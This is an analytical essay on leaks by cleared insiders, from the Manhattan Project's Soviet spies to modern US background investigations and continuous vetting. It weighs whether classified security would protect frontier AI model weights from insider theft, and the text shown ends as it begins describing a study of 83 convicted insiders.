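# Leaks by Cleared Insiders and the Security of Frontier AI Model Weights

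## Cleared insiders, model weights and the case for classified security

Governments keep some of their work secret by law and authorise access only for people they have investigated and judged trustworthy. These people are called cleared insiders, and occasionally one of them misuses that access to leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared intelligence documents with an online chat group until his arrest in 2023.

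How well governments prevent leaks by cleared insiders now matters to AI policy too. Several analysts and some officials want the most capable AI models protected the way weapon designs are, and a few want the government to run the models' development.

### What a clearance grants

In the United States, Congress has legislated on parts of the secrecy system, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, these orders typically settle who may classify information and at what levels, who may see it, and how it eventually becomes public. EO 13292, issued in 2003, reserved Top Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected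 to cause "serious damage". EO 13526 kept these definitions in 2009.

A classified programme is a government project whose information carries classification markings. Its staff work in approved buildings, on networks cut off from the public internet, and anyone who discloses the material risks prison. The Congressional Research Service puts the government's classification costs at $8.8 billion for the 2009 financial year, excluding the intelligence agencies' own spending.

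A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level, but it does not by itself grant access to that information. According to the IT Law Wiki's summary of the 2009 order, to gain access a person must show eligibility to the head of the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Need-to-know means that people see only what their jobs require, so an analyst of Russian tank production with a Top Secret clearance should never open a file on submarine propulsion. Agencies can waive this requirement for some people, including former presidents and historians. Many programmes also use compartmentalisation, dividing the work into parts so that few people can see more than one. Intelligence material protected this way is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and "TS/SCI" is shorthand for Top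 Secret combined with SCI.

Espionage means passing protected information to a foreign power, as Fuchs did. A leak, strictly, is an unauthorised disclosure to the press, the public or private persons, such as Teixeira's chat group, though in general talk about secret programmes the word also covers espionage. An agency tends to find out sooner or later when its documents reach a newspaper or a chat server, whereas a spy may work for years without anyone learning that something is missing. A public leak of an AI model would be easier to notice than espionage but would also spread further, since every government and criminal group could take a copy.

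### Why one copy of a model is enough

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts using vast quantities of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), examines how attackers might steal them. It cites figures that show why they would want to. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief avoids the cost of training. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model unmonitored and without the developer's restrictions.

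Once model weights leak, no one can recall the copies. By early 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The companies involved were Meta and the French developer Mistral.

Most government secrets are useful to an adversary for only a limited time. A report on where an army's brigades stood last month will be out of date next year, and a government that discovers the theft of a cipher can issue a new one. Classification law protects longer-lived secrets for longer. Under Executive Order 13526, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, classified records of permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. After 50 years, the only standing exemptions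 are for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of such weapons, since a bomb design still works after half a century.

Weights resemble the design in this respect, but they are also the finished product. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asks readers to imagine the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He also concedes that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not have done much for China. A stolen model keeps its capabilities but falls behind as developers release better ones. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to catch up and then keep advancing. The capability is therefore lost for good, but how much of the developer's lead is lost with it depends on which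 model is stolen and when.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Although insiders first appear at SL3, an employee recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence service presumably belongs at SL4 or SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to what the government requires for TS/SCI material. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, has since proposed a national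 programme to reach SL5, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security as one of the programme's main strands.

### The argument for classified security

Early arguments in Washington for a state-run AI project were mainly about speed. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A few months later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison throughout government rhetoric, and considers it a poor guide to policy.

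A separate argument concerns security. Aschenbrenner made it most forcefully, writing that the labs were using the security of a startup to guard what might become the most powerful weapon ever built, and that only the government could do better. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, made a longer version of the case for the consultancy Gladstone AI after a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, make the milder argument that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to business judgement.

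None of these writers sets the reasoning out in quite this form, but as far as insiders are concerned it comes to four claims:

1. Insiders are one of the main routes by which a rival could obtain the weights.
2. Classified programmes have controls against insiders that companies lack.
3. Those controls stop insiders.
4. The development of frontier models should therefore move under them.

Hardly anyone disputes that insiders are a serious danger. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, including how many people could safely have access to the weights, but they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's list of 38 methods of attack includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Harris and Harris cite a former OpenAI researcher who described a flaw, left open for months, that would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers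 undetected. They also cite intelligence officers who described how the Chinese state puts pressure on researchers through relatives at home. Most of these witnesses are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders can't check much of it. Still, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), a trade-press report on an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, suggests that the worry is not confined to people who want a government project.

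The claim that companies lack the necessary controls was easier to make in 2024 than it is now. Aschenbrenner described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets and practically no background checks. He argued that the government, by contrast, could vet staff intensely, threaten them with imprisonment and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency. Harris and Harris write that serious personnel security would involve asking staff where their relatives live, cross-checking their travel histories, monitoring their communications, and requiring them to hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection.

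Companies have begun to narrow that gap. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes such hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic. Aschenbrenner also points to private trading firms that keep their secrets well, even though someone could reveal those secrets in an hour's conversation. But hiring doesn't give a company a government's legal authority. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of a California statute that requires employers who commission an outside background report to disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that such duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody should give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

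Advocates disagree about how far the work should move. Harris and Harris plan for a government-backed project with its own secure data centres, but also recommend steps to take if no such project is created. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary and would apply federal vetting, clearances and a new classification system only to high-risk models. Actual policy stops well short of either proposal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form with "willing" companies partnerships that may include help with personnel vetting. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support public ownership for a different reason. They want models that follow democratic values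 instead of corporate profit, and their argument does not depend on whether clearances work.

Moving the work under classified security would also make it harder to employ foreign researchers. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate quoted in *Just Security*, and the ordinary clearance system is for citizens. Harris and Harris would expand a scheme that gives foreign staff limited access. The *Just Security* article argues for keeping vetting inside companies, with government help, and making it strictest for the few employees who could move raw weights.

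Those drawbacks might be acceptable if the controls stopped insiders, which is the third claim and the one the advocates argue for least. Aschenbrenner grants that the government's security record is imperfect, and lists the theft of 22 million of its clearance files among the feats of foreign intelligence services. The only number offered in support comes from an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably steal the weights from even the best-protected private lab if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project would reduce the odds to single digits. The estimate covers all methods of theft, including hacking, so it provides little evidence about insiders in particular. Harris and Harris want a better clearance process. Their sources called the Top Secret process too slow and faulted it for ignoring much publicly available information; a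 criminal record in one county may go unnoticed once the person moves across the country. The case thus rests partly on controls that nobody has built yet, although the existing ones can be judged on eighty years of experience.

### The controls in the order an insider meets them

Before an applicant starts the job, investigators look into their finances, foreign ties and past conduct, and an official then grants or refuses the clearance. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check the person's criminal, financial and other records for as long as they hold the clearance. Some agencies also require a polygraph examination, in which an examiner asks questions while instruments record breathing, pulse and sweating.

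Once at work, the employee can see only what need-to-know rules and compartments allow, and sensitive actions require two-party authorisation, which means that a second person has to approve. User activity monitoring records and analyses what people do on the network to detect misuse. Someone who obtains secret material despite these controls still has to remove it from where it is authorised to be, which security staff call exfiltration. Searches, bans on personal devices and egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a secured network in a given time, make this harder. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so egress limits may matter more for a model than for a folder of documents.

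The last control is detecting a leak after it has happened, and it loses more value than the other controls when the secret is a model. Arresting a spy who has been handing over reports for five years at least ends the supply, and the older reports keep losing value. An insider needs to succeed only once to take a complete set of weights, so an arrest afterwards may do little to limit the loss.

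## Wartime screening and the Soviet atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a state-run AI project. Its managers used early versions of background checks, need-to-know rules, compartmentalisation and surveillance. Even so, at least four people at its most secret laboratory passed information to the Soviet Union, and nobody caught any of them during the war.

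### Screening staff in a hurry

The Manhattan Project grew from little more than paper plans in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on it before the war ended. Screening so many people without computers was a huge job. One tool was the name check, in which FBI clerks searched the bureau's existing files for a person. In 1942 the bureau was receiving 110,000 name check requests a month. The big plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State turned away many applicants, but name checks could only identify people already on file.

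Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, had stricter rules. According to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), the security office cleared every civilian and soldier before they started work. Clearance required approval from army intelligence and often took a long time. An intelligence officer then lectured each new employee on the Espionage Act. From December 1943, censors read all private mail, and security staff monitored some long-distance telephone calls.

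The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two rings of fencing, badges in different colours, lists of permitted visitors for the outlying sites, and army agents in the nearby towns who enforced the limits on travel. But patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up, and the guards stopped using the fence alarm in January 1945 because the wind kept setting it off.

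Counterintelligence agents on the atomic bomb project handled more than 1,500 leaks of information to unauthorised people, over 1,000 investigations of suspected subversives and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, a Federation of American Scientists note on the project's declassified security history. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, agents looked into several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons mentioned the devastating energy in uranium 235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

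The FBI and army intelligence did identify at least one real spy. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the agencies watched Arthur Adams, a Soviet officer living illegally in the United States, and identified his source, Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the bomb project. When agents secretly searched Adams's New York apartment in 1944, they found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Neither man stood trial, because Adams escaped abroad and charging Hiskey would have risked drawing attention to the project.

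### Compartments and the weekly colloquium

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own tasks required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought the laboratory could not solve its problems unless the scientists could talk freely with each other. In return for this freedom, he accepted tight controls on outside contact.

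The rules he had settled by June 1943 were loose by the standards of a modern classified programme. People could see any written material that would help them work more effectively. A group leader could release specific information, and a division leader could give any cleared person general access with a written recommendation. Nobody regulated conversation, although security staff urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly.

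Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. According to the Department of Energy, he and Oppenheimer compromised by letting the scientific staff attend but not technicians and other employees. Groves also banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

The laboratory thus had two levels of access. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, explains in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) that technicians were supposed to see only what they needed for their assigned work, while the scientific staff saw much more. Two of the four known spies were technicians and two were scientists, so comparing them can show roughly what difference the compartments made.

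### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a young man and fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. He studied physics in Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him in Birmingham for Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project.

British security had already received word from Germany that Fuchs had been a Communist Party member. The tip was easy to discount because it came from a country under Nazi rule, where officials had every reason to denounce refugees. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, reports from the files of MI5, the British security service, that officials repeatedly failed to investigate Fuchs properly.

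MI5 had concerns about Fuchs in 1941. He still got his clearance, and Peierls vouched for him, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a history based on MI5 files. Officials at first told Peierls that he could not let Fuchs know what the work was about. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what the team was trying to do (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*), and the officials gave way. Need-to-know did little to restrict a theoretical physicist, because his job required him to understand the whole problem.

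Fuchs began spying soon after he joined. A Soviet intelligence document dates his recruitment to August 1941, on the recommendation of an exiled German communist. The National Archives' *ID card for Klaus Fuchs*, in its description of his MI5 file, instead gives the year as 1942 and states that he volunteered.

Fuchs reached the American project through an agreement between governments. Churchill and Roosevelt secretly signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. According to CNN (2019), it aimed to pool British and American brains and resources. Fuchs crossed the Atlantic later that year and eventually joined the nineteen-member British mission at Los Alamos. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared its own people, and American investigators did not vet Fuchs again. Insisting on a second check would have insulted an ally, but without one, a doubtful decision in London determined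 who could enter Los Alamos.

In New York, Fuchs worked on the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs. By his own account, he developed the theory of the plant's control system. He passed papers on the process to Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier for Soviet intelligence. In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by using explosives around its core to squeeze it inwards. He met Gold in Massachusetts in February 1945 and in Santa Fe that June, when he handed over a description of the plutonium bomb about six weeks before its first test.

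After the war Fuchs returned to Britain and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's atomic research establishment. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, was sceptical about several staff who already had clearances, and in late 1946 he reported concerns about Fuchs to MI5. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his handlers. He kept his clearance and resumed spying later that year.

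A Soviet mistake led to his exposure. Soviet embassies and consulates enciphered their cables with one-time pads, which are pages of random numbers. This method is unbreakable if each page is used only once, but the Soviets had issued duplicates of some pages. In a programme code-named Venona, American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of cables sent between 1940 and 1948. In 1949 MI5 learned that a member of the British research team in the United States, code-named REST and later CHARLES, had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944. It quickly narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, then tapped their telephones and opened their mail.

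According to the National Archives, the prosecution file shows that MI5's investigation of Fuchs produced no proof of espionage and that his conviction rested entirely on his confession. Coldspur's *Liverpool University*, an article on a research blog about the period, explains that the confession mattered so much because Venona was too sensitive to use in court. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after a series of interviews, and police arrested him in February. On 1 March he pleaded guilty to four charges in a trial that lasted an hour and a half, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

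By then Fuchs had held a clearance for more than eight years. His arrest also damaged the alliance through which he had entered Los Alamos. *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians, notes that talks on atomic cooperation between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when he was arrested.

### Greenglass, Hall, Seborer and Koval

Fuchs's confession led investigators to David Greenglass, an army machinist who had worked at Los Alamos. On 22 May 1950, according to the Nuclear Museum, Fuchs identified Gold from a photograph. Gold confessed and implicated Greenglass, who had made models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inwards, and had given the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Greenglass's arrest led the FBI to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and to Ethel Rosenberg. Greenglass confessed and spent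 nearly a decade in prison, and the Rosenbergs were executed in the electric chair.

Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. While on leave in New York in late 1944, he offered his services to the Soviets, and he later gave them data on implosion and other parts of the design. Neither he nor Fuchs knew that the other was a spy. The Department of Energy says Hall's material was an important supplement to Fuchs's and also confirmed it. Having two independent sources helped the Soviets rule out mistakes and deliberate deception. Someone who steals model weights needs a second source less, because they can soon tell whether the copy works by running the model.

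Venona pointed to Hall too, and FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess and the government never prosecuted him. The case against Fuchs had begun with the same kind of evidence, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison mainly because he confessed. The public learned about Hall only when the government released the decrypted cables in 1995, and he made a guarded admission two years later.

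Oscar Seborer's name took even longer to become public. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced his story together from FBI files and a journalist's notes from the KGB's archives. Seborer came from a New York family with many communist ties. He was studying electrical engineering when he joined the army in 1942, which sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. There he worked in a group that developed the circuit for firing all the bomb's detonators at the same moment. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet purchasing agency in New York.

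In peacetime, navy officials suspected Seborer because of his communist associations, though nobody had any evidence of espionage. He went to work at a navy sonar laboratory after finishing his master's degree in 1948. In August 1949 the laboratory's commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation. The laboratory decided in April 1950 that he could stay. He then moved to another navy office, where an officer who had known him at the laboratory reported him again, and he resigned in June 1951.

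A month later Seborer sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, and in 1952 they defected to the Soviet bloc. The FBI first heard about the spying from Jack Childs, an informant high in the American Communist Party. Needleman told Childs in 1955 that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". By then the brothers were out of reach, and an open investigation might have exposed Childs, one of the FBI's most valuable sources. Oscar Seborer died in Moscow in 2015 without facing charges, and Klehr and Haynes published his story in 2019.

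George Koval worked elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, and his case is perhaps the most embarrassing for its screeners. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and trained with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, before returning to the United States in 1940. The army sent him to Oak Ridge despite his eight years in the Soviet Union. He monitored radiation there, which gave him a reason to visit much of the site. He later worked in Dayton, Ohio, where the project produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948 and never faced trial. His role became widely known only in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

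Klehr and Haynes raise the possibility that Koval or Seborer wrote the Oak Ridge notes that agents found in Adams's apartment. If so, American counterintelligence had a spy's document in 1944 and could not trace it to him.

### What the compartments limited

Sources disagree about how much Seborer could have taken. The *New York Times* suggested in January 2020 that he probably knew more about the bomb than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr thinks this misreads the documents. As a technician, Seborer would have known about the firing circuit and methods for measuring test explosions, and perhaps something about assembling the weapon. He would have known nothing about enriching uranium or producing plutonium, and little if anything about weapons physics. Carr thinks he would have found it very hard to reach important documents in other groups, and probably impossible to obtain critical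 design records from other divisions. Carr considers Greenglass's access about as valuable. It's still unclear what Seborer passed on, although the Soviet government valued it enough to award him the Order of the Red Star in 1964.

Compartmentalisation did not fully limit what even technicians could learn. When the FBI asked about Seborer's access in 1956, Ralph Carlisle Smith, a veteran of the wartime laboratory, confirmed that staff could leave safes open as long as an authorised person was watching them. He also thought that anyone who knew a little nuclear physics could have deduced the basic idea of implosion from the information in Seborer's last division. So a technician could learn the principle, but probably not enough to build a bomb.

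Fuchs faced hardly any of these limits. He could attend technical meetings that brought the divisions together, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. According to Carr, he was almost the only senior researcher who knew both how to design the weapon and how to produce the material for it. Compartments restricted the two technicians much more than Fuchs, who had the most to give away. Oppenheimer had good reason to allow this, since the laboratory needed its scientists to work on one another's problems. An AI project that gave its best researchers the same freedom would take a similar risk.

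These spies mostly passed on knowledge, which they could carry in their heads or on a few sheets of paper. The nearest equivalent in AI is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. The atomic cases are good evidence that vetting can fail, but weaker evidence about whether an insider could remove several terabytes of weights unnoticed.

### How many spies, and how much time they saved

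The number of known spies at Los Alamos has doubled from two to four since the Cold War ended. Until 1995 the public knew only of Fuchs and Greenglass. The Venona release that year added Hall, and Seborer became the fourth in 2019, so the true number may be higher still.

The size of the staff is harder to pin down, partly because the laboratory kept its population secret and took no official census until April 1946. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory history gives figures for separate groups:

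| Group at Los Alamos | Approximate number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Civil service employees | 1,700 | March 1945 |
| Special Engineer Detachment (soldiers with technical training) | 1,823 | October 1945 |
| Women's Army Corps | 260 | August 1945 |
| Military police | 490 | Authorised wartime strength |
| Provisional Engineer Detachment (soldiers who ran the site's services) | 465 | Highest strength given |

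These add up to about 4,700. The table leaves out University of California employees, including civilian scientists. Wellerstein estimates that contractors employed a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos. That suggests a staff of 5,000 to 7,000 in 1945, out of a total population of about 8,200, including families. More people must have worked there over the course of the war, because people came and went. A reasonable figure for later comparisons is four known spies among roughly 6,000 staff.

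Many of those 6,000 were cooks, drivers, guards and clerks who could have told the Soviets little about the design. Counting only people with technical access would make the rate considerably higher. Greenglass and Seborer both belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, which had fewer than 2,000 members.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test (The Moscow Times, 2019). Historians commonly estimate that Fuchs's information brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. After the Cold War, Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapons scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs.

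Even so complete a theft saved the Soviets only one or two years. The design spared them many experiments and dead ends, but it didn't provide any uranium or plutonium, and producing these was arguably the hardest part of making a bomb. They still had to build an industry before they could use Fuchs's information. Model weights are a finished product, so stealing them would probably save a determined rival a larger share of the work.

 

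### Was the war a special case?

Defenders of the clearance system can reply that these failures happened in unusual circumstances. The Soviet Union was an ally, Germany might have been building a bomb, and speed mattered more than almost anything else. Kassimeris and Price support part of this defence. During the war, the authorities cleared a significant number of scientists with communist views whom they would have refused in peacetime. On this reading, officials knew about the warning sign in Fuchs's case but decided that their need for a good physicist outweighed it.

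The alliance with the Soviet Union explains less about the failures of wartime screening than it seems to. British and American leaders never meant to share the bomb with Moscow, and by June 1945 Churchill had banned anyone connected with Tube Alloys from visiting the Soviet Union. The project's security staff also looked for communists throughout the war, as their 1,000 investigations of suspected subversives suggest.

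The defence is weaker for the years after 1945. In early 1946 Alan Nunn May, another British atomic scientist, confessed to spying for the Soviets after a defector in Canada had exposed him. MI5 then rechecked its information on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left. Fuchs was both, but neither this review nor the surveillance of 1947 exposed him. In 1948, with the war over and the Soviet Union no longer an ally, Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over their communist connections, while Fuchs, its head of theoretical physics, went on supplying Soviet intelligence.

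Seborer's case is more mixed. The American loyalty checks of 1949 to 1951 helped push him out of secret work, and in August 1950 the State Department told his brother that he would not get a clearance. Peacetime vetting was better than wartime vetting at spotting communists, but it took nearly two years to get Oscar Seborer out of the navy, and it worked only because his politics and his family had left traces. Investigators would have found much less on a spy without such ties.

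Haste is the least reassuring part of this defence when applied to AI. A government trying to build advanced AI before a rival would also hire quickly, depend on a small number of exceptional researchers, many of them foreign-born, and feel the same pressure to overlook security doubts about a recruit. If wartime haste excuses the Manhattan Project's screening, it is also a reason not to expect much better screening from an AI project run in the same way.

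The British government responded to the Fuchs case by introducing positive vetting for people in atomic work. Until then, officials had mostly checked whether a name already appeared in their records. Under the new system, officials investigated a person's life before granting access. Later clearance systems were based on the same idea.

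## Background investigations and continuous vetting

American agencies now combine a background investigation with continuous vetting, which should catch more than a wartime name check did. How well this would protect a model's weights depends partly on who the thief is. A foreign agent might take the job to steal the weights, or an honest employee might decide to steal them years after passing every check.

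### From questionnaire to grant

Applicants first fill out a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which asks about relatives, foreign contacts, past jobs and addresses, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Giving deliberately false answers is a crime. The government has started to replace the form with a simpler one but had collected only about 300 of the new forms by mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council oversees Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018.

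Investigators then compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency makes 85 percent of the federal government's clearance decisions. It completed more than 2.6 million background investigations of all kinds in the financial year ending September 2025.

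In the next step, adjudication, an official weighs the results against 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each guideline lists disqualifying factors, which for finances include unpaid debts, compulsive gambling and wealth that a person's known income cannot explain.

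A disqualifying factor does not automatically lead to refusal. As Jones explains in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, adjudicators consider nine aspects of the person's conduct, including how serious and recent it was, the person's age at the time and how likely it is to happen again. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. If the clearance is granted, need-to-know rules still limit what the person sees.

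The process takes months, although it has become faster. In the category that includes Top Secret clearances, the fastest 90 percent of cases averaged 220 days from start to finish in the third quarter of 2025 and 148 days in the first quarter of 2026, against the council's target of 75. The category that includes Secret clearances averaged 85 days in early 2026, against a target of 40. These figures are rough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more (GAO, December 2025).

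About 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work before it is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. They can start after a preliminary decision based on the questionnaire, fingerprints and a few quick checks. For people who need a clearance, the equivalent is an interim clearance. DCSA made about 91,200 interim decisions for contractors in the 2025 financial year.

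Jones analyses a 2017 letter to Congress from the Defense Department about 486 contractors whom it had refused a final clearance. The department had already given 165 of them an interim clearance, and 151 of those 165 had concealed problems that only the full investigation uncovered. By the time such problems are found, an employee with an interim clearance may have had access for months, which is more than enough time to copy a model. An AI project would therefore need to keep new staff away from the weights until the full investigation was complete.

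### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Until a few years ago, investigators normally reinvestigated cleared people only after a long interval. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, the interval in 2017 was six years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret, because backlogs had led officials to extend the usual schedule. Someone arrested soon after an investigation could keep a clearance for years if nobody reported the arrest.

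Continuous vetting is meant to close this gap. Agencies add what they know to the results of the automated checks, and investigators follow up when something looks serious. At the end of June 2026, DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation, with a few exceptions. Contractors with clearances must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

Agencies have already finished enrolling clearance holders in continuous vetting. In December 2024 David Cattler, then director of DCSA, told reporters that about four million of them were enrolled (Defense One (2025)). By mid-2026 agencies had enrolled 78 percent of everyone the federal government vets, including people in positions that require no clearance. The council plans to enroll the rest by September 2028.

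When the system finds something, it sends an alert to security staff. Alissa Czyz, a director at the Government Accountability Office, told Congress that alerts requiring review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 financial year to more than 100,000 in the second quarter of 2025 (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*). Jones estimates from the council's charts that new actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 a quarter later in 2025 and then dropped to about 50,000, for reasons the council has not explained.

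An earlier Performance Accountability Council report gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would receive about 45 a year. Presumably very few would concern a spy, but someone would have to look into each. The same report includes a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier than the old system did for people in high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones.

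Earlier warnings help only if someone acts on them, and DCSA has fallen behind on investigating them. The number of alert cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reports complaints from contractors that some people with unresolved cases are still working in trusted positions, and that nobody can reliably say when DCSA will resolve those cases. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency began gathering more information on how it handles alerts after such complaints.

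Similar problems may exist outside the Defense Department. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's findings at the Department of Homeland Security. The department disputes the findings and denies that these employees spent years in national security positions without appropriate vetting.

The council planned to finish Trusted Workforce 2.0 as a whole by September 2026 and now expects to finish in September 2028. Much of the delay comes from a new computer system for background investigations, which the Defense Department expected to complete in 2019 and now hopes to complete in 2027. Through 2024, the department spent $2.4 billion on this system and the older ones it will replace, and it projects spending another $2.2 billion through 2031. For now, continuous vetting runs on the older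 systems. A version that checks more sources of data should reach clearance holders in fiscal year 2028.

In its report for the second quarter of 2026, the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of delays to continuous vetting. According to an article republished by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians, 45 percent of contractors in a Government Accountability Office survey saw no change in their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff. An AI project that adopted this system today would be adopting an incomplete reform.

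### What 83 convictions show about screening

Even a finished vetting system can flag insiders only if they show warning signs. The best evidence on what those signs might be comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department founded in 1986 after the exposure of John Walker's Navy spy ring.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who deliberately removed Defense Department material without authorisation. All were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. At least 53 held a clearance when they began removing material. The researchers used only public sources and recorded 392 variables for each case. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

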